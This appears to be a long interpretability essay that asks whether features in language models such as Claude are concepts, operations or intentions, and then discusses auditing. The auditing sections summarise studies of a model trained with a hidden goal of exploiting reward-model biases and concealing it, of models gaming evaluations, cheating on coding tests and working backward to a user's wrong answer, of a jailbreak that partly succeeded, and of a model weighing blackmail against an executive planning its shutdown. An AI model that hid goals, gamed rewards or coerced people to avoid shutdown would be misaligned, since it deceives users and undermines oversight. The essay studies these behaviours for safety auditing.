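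Attention heads provide a better reply, because a head multiplies the vector it reads by a matrix, so what it writes depends on what it has read. *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* describes heads whose matrices turn words into their opposites. In a test of 54 pairs of opposites that used only the model's weights, the best head in Pythia-1B scored the listed opposite highest among all 108 words just over 60% of the time. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". Judged by eye, 11 of 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters had such heads. Disabling the best head damaged antonym prediction more than disabling any other head in only two of the four models tested, so other heads must also contribute.

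Kamath and colleagues connect heads of this kind to features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the step from "small" to "large" runs through a limited set of heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find that attention scores are high where features in the query and the key align. In the French example, features for "opposite" contribute to the query. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited them, the model became much less likely to write "grand" (large) and began to write "petit" or words close to it in meaning, such as "faible" (weak). Inhibiting "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

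On this evidence, the "opposite" features help determine when the heads act on "small", and the heads turn "small" into "large". The features select an operation that other components carry out. Todd and colleagues describe function vectors in much the same way. The case for giving "say a capital" even that role is weaker, because promoting a class of words could explain much of what it does.

### Units that take an argument

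The fixed-direction argument applies to transcoder features, but the model itself may work differently. A single computation in an MLP layer whose output varies with its input could appear in a transcoder as many features, each with a fixed output. Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Chen and colleagues raised this problem in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025) and proposed a different kind of unit. They use the 6 + 9 feature as their example. They accept that a lookup table describes the model's addition accurately in a sense, but think it misses the underlying structure. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so one simple transformation could handle many different sums.

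Their replacement for an MLP layer is

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x$$

An encoder vector $e_t$ and a threshold $b_t$ determine whether unit $t$ is active, as in a transcoder, and training keeps most units inactive. An active transcoder feature writes a fixed vector $d_t$, but an active unit here multiplies the input by a matrix, $U_t V_t$. A "capital of" unit could therefore turn the direction for Texas into the one for Austin and the direction for California into the one for Sacramento. The matrices have ranks from 32 to 512, so the proof about rank-one matrices doesn't apply to them.

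In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures reproduced the MLP's output more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computing power, at the same sparsity. In the 18-layer research model, the mixtures' responses to small input changes were also closer to the real MLP's. A transcoder is at a disadvantage here because a small change in its input can only move its output along the decoder vectors of the few active features. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar design with tens of thousands of specialised sublayers, whose matrices have full rank but share some parameters.

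Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They could tell when a unit was active about as easily as they could for a transcoder feature, but found it harder to work out what the unit did. They intend features to remain the nodes of an attribution graph, with the units labeling the edges to show how one feature becomes another. An operation would then be something that happens between features rather than a feature itself.

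Some edges in their trial graphs had interpretable labels of this kind, but many others ran through units that respond to common words such as "is". The link from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature ran through a unit for France, not one for capitals. A unit that can take an argument doesn't necessarily correspond to an operation a person would recognise.

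## The case for calling them intentions

The labels "say Austin" and "planned word" sound like descriptions of what a model is about to do. Classing the features as concepts or operations leaves that out, because a concept of a rabbit can be active when nobody means to write the word, and an operation gives its result whether or not anyone wants it. An intention represents an action and helps bring it about.

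Philosophers often explain this difference through direction of fit. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out in 1957 that a grocery list can have two uses. If the list is an inventory of what is in a bag, any mismatch is an error in the list. A shopper can also use the list to decide what to put in the bag, and then a mismatch is an error in the bag's contents. Millikan calls the inventory a descriptive representation and the shopping list a directive one.

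Millikan defines directive and descriptive representations by their function. A thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type has survived. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the system that uses it into producing what it represents. It is descriptive if the system using it can do its own job properly only when the representation is true. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet helps someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there. A thing can have a function that it usually fails to perform, so desires are directive even though many never come true.

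Intentions are directive, and their two forms match the two kinds of feature fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a distinction, often credited to John Searle, between the intention to do something later and the intention to be doing it now. If features can be intentions at all, a planned-word feature would be an intention to say the word later, and a "say X" feature would be an intention to be saying it now.

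### Predicting a token and producing it

The difficulty is that a language model learns by predicting text. During pre-training it only reads, assigning a probability $p_v$ to each token $v$ as the next token in a text that someone else wrote. If the next token is in fact $x$, training adjusts the model to raise $\log p_x$. The resulting pressure on the logit of each token $v$ is

$$\mathbb{1}[v = x] - p_v$$

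where the first term is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Suppose that "say Austin" features have helped to raise the probability of "Austin" to 0.9, leaving 0.05 for "Houston", and the text continues with "Houston". The pressure is then −0.9 on "Austin" and +0.95 on "Houston". Training corrects the model and leaves the text alone, just as a shopkeeper corrects an inventory. At this stage the features help to describe a text.

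When the same model generates text, its features still add the same amounts to the same logits, but a sampling procedure now picks a token and appends it to the text. Predicting "Austin" therefore makes "Austin" likely to appear, and there is no independent text to check the prediction against.

Developers of chat models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a text and receives a score $R$. In the simplest version of the method, the pressure on each logit is

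$$R\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = y] - p_v\big)$$

where $y$ is the token that the model itself wrote. The formula looks almost the same, but it no longer contains anyone else's text. Training now preserves a feature that promotes "Austin" if writing "Austin" tends to earn a good score. On a theory like Millikan's, this could give a descriptive feature a directive function. Both stages probably shaped the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and an attribution graph doesn't show how much each contributed.

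Millikan's main proposal offers a way to avoid choosing between description and direction. Some representations, which Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, do both at once. A hen's food call indicates to its chicks that there is food and directs them to come. The chicks can respond without combining a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan therefore considers such representations more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directions, which are useless until an animal can combine them.

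Human intentions may belong to the same type. Someone who has decided to do something needs a representation to guide the action and must also take the action into account when making other plans. Millikan argues that one representation probably serves both purposes, since storing the same thing twice would be wasteful. Unlike the hen's call, which describes one thing and directs another, an intention describes the same future action that it directs.

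"Say Austin" features resemble intentions in one respect, because they predict that "Austin" comes next and help make that true. But their only known use is to raise a logit, and the sampling procedure, which is outside the network, turns the prediction into an act. Claude's "rabbit" features are a better match because they help produce the last word of the line and also help fit the earlier words to that expected ending.

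The pushmi-pullyu label may not distinguish much, however. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the claim that simple representations are of this type, when added to the core of theories that ground content in function, implies that every representation is both descriptive and directive. If so, the label applies to "say Austin" features just as it does to everything else a model represents.

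### Representations and triggers

A state can shape behaviour without representing anything. When a motoneuron fires, a muscle contracts, but it would be odd to say that the firing represents the command to contract. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such states triggers and proposes that a directive state is a representation, rather than a trigger, only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours.

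One of Ward's examples, a state in the brain's premotor cortex that leads to grasping, passes because it can produce the grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions. The intention to get the last ingredient for dinner passes too, since someone could carry it out by going to a shop or asking a neighbour. The state's contribution must also be specific, so that small changes to it produce corresponding changes in the outcome. Brain states that maintain balance help a person throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing.

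By this standard, "say Austin" features are triggers, because they lead to one token in one way. "Say a capital" features are harder to classify because they contribute to writing "Austin", "Sacramento" or "Constantinople", depending on the place. If the outcome is that the model writes a capital, these are different ways of reaching it. But each answers a different question, so it seems more natural to count them as different outcomes.

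Planned-word features meet the test for directive representations more clearly than "Say X" features do. When Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" feature at the newline, the model led up to the word differently depending on the couplet. In a couplet about moonlight it used a moonlit path, and in one about boxes of books it wrote of "stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The effect also depended on which feature was injected, since injecting "green" instead produced lines that ended in "green". These results support calling the features directive representations, but blueprints and desires are directive representations too, so intentions have to meet further conditions.

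### What an intention does

The most influential account of those conditions is Bratman's (1987) planning theory, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Settling some matters in advance helps people because they can't deliberate about everything at the moment of action, and because they need to coordinate what they do now with what they do later and with other people.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), illustrates the theory with an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether to go and raises the problem of how to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would solve it, but Bratman also plans to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules it out. A taxi or a bus after the meeting would fit both plans, so Bratman only has to compare them on speed, convenience and cost. Having made the plan, Bratman will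 not normally reconsider whether to go.

An intention therefore settles a question, prompts reasoning about means, rules out incompatible options and resists reconsideration. Not all philosophers accept that intentions are mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, inspired by Anscombe, on which to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it. On that view no feature could be an intention, although a model that has written "His hunger was like a" might count as being on the way to writing "rabbit". Looking for intentions among features makes sense only on a theory like Bratman's, which treats intentions as mental states.

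#### Settling on a word

At the newline of the carrot couplet, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active. They can't both be intentions in Bratman's sense, because the line has only one last word and Bratman holds that it is irrational to intend two things one believes can't both happen. It is more natural to see them as options the model has not yet chosen between.

Some looser notions would fit. Bratman accepts that a person may try for two incompatible goals in the hope of achieving one, and calls this endeavouring instead of intending. Other philosophers have proposed partial intentions, by analogy with partial beliefs. These could suit features, which are active to different degrees, but so could partial beliefs. A reader who thought that the line would probably end in "rabbit" and might end in "habit" would also represent both words with different strengths. Unlike a reader,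 who can stay undecided until the word arrives, a writer eventually has to choose.

It isn't clear that Claude chooses between "rabbit" and "habit" before the text it has written forces the choice. Lindsey and colleagues note that the planned-word features are active only at the newline. Each position in the model receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so nothing written later can change the features at the newline, and both candidates remain available for the whole line. The text alone may eliminate "habit", since hardly anything but an animal can follow "His hunger was like a starving". To show that the model had already chosen internally, researchers would need to find a point before "like" at which the "habit" features had lost their influence.

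#### Finding the means

The choice of "like" is the best evidence for reasoning about means, because the comparison is a way to get the line from a man's hunger to a rabbit.

Simple association could produce the same result, because rabbits often appear in comparisons. The samples published by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it plays a part. Three of the four lines written with "rabbit" injected use "like a", and three of the four written with "green" injected end in an adjective followed by "and green" ("wet and green", "vibrant and green" and "helpful and green"). The model seems to reuse one construction for each word. Eight selected lines are a small sample, and people also rely on favourite phrases. But the couplet experiments don't show the model comparing one lead-in with another, the way Bratman's traveller compares a taxi with a bus.

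Qwen-3's choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case, because only one is correct for a given noun. Hanna and Ameisen also measured how much of the total influence on the article passed through planned-word features. The share was larger when a model correctly wrote "an" than when it wrongly wrote "a", but it was never large. Much of the remaining influence probably came from features that promote articles in general.

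According to Bratman, someone who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary must either intend the means or give up the end. He therefore doesn't treat an intention as just another reason to be weighed against others. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the general preference for "a" often outweighs a planned noun that needs "an", and the models may then write the noun anyway, so the planned noun behaves more like one consideration among many.

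#### Ruling out rivals

In Bratman's example, the plan to meet a friend filters out the limousine as an option. The plan to rhyme similarly limits the options in the carrot couplet. Features for the sound of "grab it" activate the candidate words, so the candidates are words that rhyme with it.

However, this filter works by supplying suitable candidates, and there is no sign of a later check that rejects unsuitable ones. When the researchers injected "rabbit" after a first line ending in "light", the model built a coherent line around a word that didn't rhyme. An agent that planned to write a rhyming couplet should have noticed the conflict. Steering may have been strong enough to overwhelm such a check, so the result is only weak evidence against one. But it does suggest that the planned word and the requirement to rhyme aren't parts of a single plan that the model keeps consistent.

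#### Resisting reconsideration

On Bratman's account, habit usually determines whether someone reconsiders a plan, so sticking to it doesn't require a decision. Learning that the action is impossible obliges a person to reconsider, while learning of a further reason in favour normally doesn't. Many cases fall in between. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a concert may find that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. It can be reasonable to go in anyway, even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the quartet, because comparing takes time and may disrupt other plans.

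This reason for stability applies less well to a language model. The model makes a new pass through its layers for every token, which takes about the same amount of computation whether or not it revises its plan. It still has a reason to be consistent, since a line that changes direction halfway through may not make sense.

The representation at the newline persists only because later text can't alter it, so its persistence isn't evidence of resistance to reconsideration. Such resistance would mean that the model kept using the representation after the text had made a different ending more likely, and the carrot experiments didn't test this.

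### An impulse to say "9"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27", even though its features for 4 + 5 push it towards "9" by default. Lindsey and colleagues describe this push as an impulse. In the attribution graph, features for the type of expression help determine whether the model outputs 9 or uses it as an intermediate step.

In Bratman's theory, desires compete, but an intention normally controls what a person does when the time comes. The push towards "9" loses when the model answers, so it is not an intention. It is reasonable to compare it to an impulse that someone overrules.

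But the word "impulse" could easily apply to too much. A logit is a sum of many contributions, so most tokens the model doesn't choose still receive some support. When Claude answers "Austin" to the question about Dallas, the "Texas" features probably also support "Houston", but it would be misleading to say that the model resists an urge to name it. "9" is different because the claim is that the model would say it by default. If so, suppressing the features for the type of expression should make "9" more likely. The researchers themselves call the graph suggestive of a general strategy.

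Whatever the best name for it, the case shows that a "say X" feature can push towards a word without the model being committed to writing it.

### Planning, or predicting someone who plans

Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude is "not simply predicting its own future output" when it composes the couplet. Their reasons are that it considers several alternatives and that pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. They also see working backwards from a goal as a hallmark of planning, and cite a second example in which the model works back from an answer that a user suggested.

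A sceptic can accept all these findings and reply that a good predictor of poetry would behave the same way. Human poets often plan their rhymes, so guessing the planned rhyme helps to predict the word after "His hunger was". Training on human verse therefore rewards a model for representing likely endings early and using them to predict the words in between. Two active candidates would then reflect uncertainty about the ending, and changing the expected ending should also change the predictions for the words before it. When the model generates text, those predictions determine the words of the line.

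The interventions therefore show that the representation helps cause the line, but not whether the representation is a decision or an expectation. The definition of latent planning that Hanna and Ameisen use doesn't separate the two either. Although its two conditions exclude information that a probe can decode but that doesn't affect the output, a predictor that uses an expected ending to choose its lead-in satisfies both.

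The sceptic's reply is decisive only if expectations can't be intentions, and some philosophers think they can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman once defined intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations" motivated by a desire for their fulfilment. On this view, a traveller's intention to fly home is an expectation of flying home that helps make it happen.

Bratman objected that Velleman's theory counts too many expectations as intentions. People can expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word without intending to, yet the theory seems to imply that they would be moved to fulfil these expectations. The objection is even stronger for language models, because sampling tends to fulfil every prediction in proportion to its probability. If a text is full of spelling mistakes, a model that has learned to predict such texts will make more of them, but it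 would be strange to conclude that it intends each one.

An ending that a model aims for must differ in some further way from an error it merely expects to make, and Anscombe's work suggests how. If someone fails to do what they intended, and had no false beliefs about how to do it, the mistake is in what they did and not in what they thought. So a model that aimed at "rabbit" should treat an unsuitable word in its own line as a fault in the line, while a model that merely expected "rabbit" should treat the word as evidence that it had guessed wrong.

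### Reading attitudes from a model's internals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to draw distinctions of this kind in general. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system doesn't show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even after finding a complete proposition, researchers would need to know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or supposes it for the sake of argument, because its behaviour would differ in each case. Philosophers call these relations propositional attitudes, and intention is another.

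Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which another system would record a model's most significant attitudes as they change. The example is a chess program. Its log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the carrot couplet might contain either of these invented entries:

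- Goal: this line ends in "rabbit".
- Judgement (60% confidence): this line will end in "rabbit".

An active "rabbit" feature doesn't by itself support attributing either a goal or a judgement to the model, because it doesn't specify a line, an ending or an attitude. When the researchers injected a word's feature at the newline in steering experiments, the word usually appeared at the end of the line and not straight away. This is evidence that the content concerns the ending, but it doesn't show whether the model has a goal or is making a judgement.

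Theories of mental content suggest two sources of evidence for that choice: what a state correlates with (principles of information) and what it leads the system to do (principles of use). For a feature, these correspond to what it detects and what it promotes. A standard principle of use is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Behavior therefore reveals a goal only in combination with beliefs. If Claude has the goal of ending the line in "rabbit", a change in its information about the available means should change how it tries to get there. For example, if it is instructed to avoid comparisons, it should look for another way to reach the word.

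Chalmers doubts that current tools can identify goals reliably. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs about a board game because they can check its output against the real board, but they have no comparable record of a model's goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and it isn't obvious that any of their features encode attitudes. A separate feature might mark something as a goal, while some other mechanism binds that feature to a content. If researchers found such a marker active alongside the "rabbit" feature in one poem and the "green" feature in another, that would be much better evidence for intentions than the word features alone.

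Chalmers also discusses a well-known feature in an earlier Claude model that is active when the model flatters its user. The model might have the goal of flattering people, but it might just be disposed to flatter them, without representing flattery at all. "Say Austin" likewise describes a disposition to write a word, which a model could have without the goal of writing it.

Talking about a model's goals doesn't require deciding whether models have minds. Chalmers suggests a generalised notion of attitudes that applies even to a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and aims at another. In that sense, we can reasonably call "rabbit" a goal of the model while it writes the line. But a thermostat doesn't settle questions in advance or reason about means, so having goals in this sense requires much less than having intentions.

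### Reading another writer's couplet

One way to separate prediction from decision is to compare a model writing a couplet with the same model reading someone else's. A model receives only tokens, so if the preceding text is identical, its internal state at the newline will be the same whether it wrote that text or a person pasted it in. The two conditions can differ only if the text indicates who is writing, as chat formats do by marking the user's and assistant's turns. An experimenter could put the same first line in each turn, make clear in the user's turn that the user is quoting a finished poem, and then compare the features at the newline.

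Activity alone wouldn't settle the question. Millikan describes cells in monkeys' brains that fire both when the animal is about to pick up a small piece of food and when it sees another monkey do so. She suggests that such cells may both describe another's action and direct one's own. A "rabbit" feature that was active in both turns could work the same way, so the experimenter should also steer the feature and compare its effects.

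| Result | Best interpretation |
|---|---|
| Active in both turns, with the same effects | A prediction about the text, whoever writes it |
| Active in both turns, with an additional effect when the model writes | Shared content with a directive use |
| Active only when the model writes | A directive representation |

The first result would also fit a pushmi-pullyu representation that doesn't distinguish between writers. It would still count against calling the feature an intention, because people don't normally intend the endings of other people's poems.

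### Disturbing the plan

The other test is to change the line without intervening on the planned-word features. After the newline, an experimenter could insert words that make it harder to end the line with "rabbit", such as words that leave no natural place for a comparison, and let the model continue. If the model finds another way to end the line with "rabbit", the representation meets Ward's condition within a single poem and shows some of the stability that Bratman describes. Repeating the run with the "rabbit" features suppressed would show whether they were responsible, since the poem's first line, about a carrot, also makes the word more likely.

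Hanna and Ameisen's tests with Qwen-3 come close to this. Given the wrong article, the best models sometimes still wrote the intended noun. This is evidence of persistence, but the result, such as "a accountant", is ungrammatical. A more flexible planner could write "a trained accountant", which keeps the noun and fixes the grammar. In the tests with numbers, the largest models tended instead to change the answer to fit a wrong verb.

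A predictor trained on competent writers would probably learn to make such repairs too, because competent writers make them. Recovering from a disturbance would therefore rule out a trigger or a stock phrase, but not a prediction. Combining the tests would give the strongest evidence for an intention if, after the same awkward opening, the model steered back towards "rabbit" in its own couplet but predicted whatever ending now fitted best in the user's.

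## What the classification changes for auditing

An auditor checking a model before release seldom has time to run tests like these on every suspicious feature, and often has only a label to interpret, such as "reward", "fake" or "harmful request". If the feature is a concept, the model may merely have recognised something. If it is part of an operation, the auditor should check where else the model uses the same step. An intention would be more worrying, because a model pursuing a goal may find another way to reach it after its developer blocks one.

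### A goal and a habit in the same model

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a test case by giving a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, which are often used to score a language model's responses during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained their model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. They held back the other five as a test. If the model acted on those too, it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

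Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represents the biases. In ordinary text, it is active almost only at mentions of the invented study. When the researchers formatted 100 short questions and statements as chats with an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without the chat format, it was active in only one, which asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerns poems.

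So the model represents the biases whenever it acts as the assistant, but it might not use them. To test this, the researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones. One of the untrained biases is a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppression cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. After an answer about law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services about crimes in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. Of these two behaviors, Marks and colleagues had trained only the advice to vote.

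These behaviours have little in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The model had also become more likely to act on new biases described in the prompt, which a fixed list of habits can't explain. This is good evidence that the model has a goal, in the modest sense of a representation that leads to one outcome by different means.

When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features promoted this answer only weakly. Features for herbs and other cooking topics contributed more, directly raising the logit for chocolate despite having no obvious connection with it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had also given the model a hardwired habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. The goal still contributed, since steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

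An auditor who saw only the outputs couldn't tell the goal from the habit, and each needs a different fix. Training the model not to put chocolate in soup would probably leave the goal intact, along with the other behaviours it drives. If the developer removed only the goal, the model might still sometimes add chocolate. The developer would have to address both, then check behaviours that neither fix had targeted.

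### Working back from the user's answer

In another case, every feature involved looks harmless. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

The attribution graph shows where the 0.8 came from. Features for the user's 4 and "divide by 5" features together activate features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, which then activate "say 8" features. The "divide by 5" features depend on the 5 in the problem and in the model's own working. Suppressing either the "4 / 5 = 0.8" features or the "say 8" features made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features also moved the model away from 0.8.

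The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested, and the model's working consistently arrived at that answer. For comparison, they used a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. On that problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and ended with the right answer, whatever the user suggested.

An auditor who examined only the division features would find a correct operation, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. The "say 8" features could also contribute to an honest answer. The fault is in the path between them, which starts from the user's conclusion and works backward to a step that is supposed to lead to it. Only a graph or a test like the one with varied hints would reveal this.

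Reporting that the model meant to mislead the user would go too far, because the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for flattery or for using hints might be involved, but they didn't find any. They also had a clear idea of what they were looking for, which auditors often lack.

### Recognising a harmful request

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, so an active "harmful request" feature doesn't by itself show an auditor that the model will refuse. Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, feed more general features for harmful requests, which promote refusal features deeper in the model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model learns about the dangers from ordinary text, and that later training connects them to refusals.

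In one case, a user tricked the model into starting to give dangerous instructions. Features for the specific danger were soon active at about 80% of the level they reached when a user made the same request directly and the model refused. But the model finished its sentence before refusing. The researchers describe a competition between refusing and completing an explanation the model had begun. An auditor could have correctly reported that the model recognised the danger while it was still complying.

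The same gap appears in the features that control whether a model answers a question. In chats, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The label "known answer" therefore describes how the model treats a question, which it may still answer wrongly.

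Activating a detector doesn't always produce the expected action, either. When the researchers activated "unknown name" features in a question about Michael Jordan, the model didn't refuse to answer. An auditor who wants to predict an action from a feature has to test whether the feature produces that action, ideally in the context where it matters.

### "Reasoning" features that respond to words

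Auditors may also want to know whether a model is reasoning about a problem or just writing in the style of reasoning. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by picking those whose activity differs most between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. But written reasoning is full of stock words such as "wait", and a feature for one of these words would stand out just as clearly. Steering with it might make the model write "wait" more often and seem more reflective, although the feature has nothing to do with checking earlier steps.

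Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how common this is. They chose 100 candidate features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. This noticeably increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations that make up the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

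For 248 of the features that had passed this test, a language model guessed what each feature detected, then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that shouldn't. It found counterexamples of both kinds, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The standard was strict, since the search could run for ten rounds and needed only three counterexamples of each kind. A feature that tracked reasoning fairly well could still fail. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread across many features. Their results don't apply directly to features such as "Texas", which researchers found by tracing a particular answer and then tested by swapping. But an auditor shouldn't report that a model is reasoning just because a feature chosen by comparing two sets of texts is active.

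### What "fake" can mean

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also audited the hidden-goal model with the Jacobian lens, which reads out words that an internal state makes more likely. Just as the model began to respond, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. This agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues found using a transcoder, so there is good evidence that the concept is constantly present. The lens readings alone don't show that the model acts on it.

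Other readings are harder to interpret. The word "fake" came up in four audits, where it seems to have referred to different things.

| Situation | Likely meaning of "fake" |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails in an invented scenario | The scenario is artificial |
| Claude Opus 4.5 reads fabricated search results | The results are untrustworthy |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug and inserts one | The bug is the model's own invention |
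| A model that has learned to cheat on coding tasks begins an ordinary one | Unclear |

In the first situation, Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's emails, and it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model responded, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening". An auditor might take these words for a plan to blackmail the executive, but the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 unmodified runs. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as the model considering coercion, though some of the words may only reflect an understanding of what the emails make possible.

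The researchers then removed the lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In this case "fake" had helped keep the model from misbehaving, so an auditor who had classed it as an intention to deceive would have expected the opposite effect.

The last row of the table concerns a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained in stages. It was first trained on invented documents about cheating on coding tests, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and forced each response to begin with "I". Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already common at that position after the first stage, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. They became more common after the second stage and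 less common after safety training. An auditor may learn something about the model's inclinations from how often these words appear, but their mere presence could come from the text it was trained on.

### Reading activations as sentences

A single word can't distinguish "this is fake" from "I will fake this". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that produces whole sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser (AV) turns an internal state $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to recover the state from that text. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

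$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

The trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the model's internal states, but the objective doesn't require the text to be true, and the verbaliser often produces false details about the prompt. The researchers trust general themes more, along with claims that recur over several tokens.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the tool on the hidden-goal model. A language-model agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is substantial, but most audits still failed.

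The successes depended on distinguishing the model's goal from its individual habits. Sparse autoencoders gave the agents features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. The new tool mainly helped the agents connect an odd behaviour they had already found to its cause, and didn't help them find many more. This worked only when the researchers trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the bias feature. When they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its texts mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

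The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the hidden-goal model, so it contains some information about the invented documents itself. When it names the Oxford study, an auditor learns that the hidden-goal model contains information about the study, but can be less sure that the particular internal state did.

#### Noticing a discrepancy

The timing of a readout can help separate a plan from a reaction. In one audit, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. An attribution graph supports this conclusion. It shows that the model had already worked out an answer ending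 in 91 while reading the question and relied on that more than on the tool's output.

Gurnee and colleagues describe what appears to be the same scenario. Their lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything, when there was no discrepancy to hide. The system prompt had described tool calls as private, which probably explains the word. The lens also showed "secret" right after the wrong result, so the two interpretability tools give partly different timings. Neither reading justifies reporting a plan to deceive.

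#### Suspecting a test

Auditors also need to know whether a model thinks it is being tested, since it may behave better if it does. In a test of destructive coding, the verbaliser's texts indicated this suspicion in 16% of cases, although Opus 4.6 never voiced it. The figure was 26% for problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary conversations. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking about tests and fell when they steered it away.

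The measure can still flag a conversation about testing when the model doesn't believe it is being tested. It flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the measure isn't calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, so the rates are useful only for comparing one condition with another.

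#### A belief about rewards

One experiment gives better evidence that these texts can capture a belief and not just an upcoming word. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbaliser's text for a token at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector at that token alone made odd answers much more common.

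In a similar experiment with the carrot couplet, the researchers had changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, and the model often wrote "mouse". That edit may have promoted the word directly, like a "say X" feature. Changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't directly promote odd or even numbers, so the vector more likely changed how the model represented its situation. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

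### What an audit can miss

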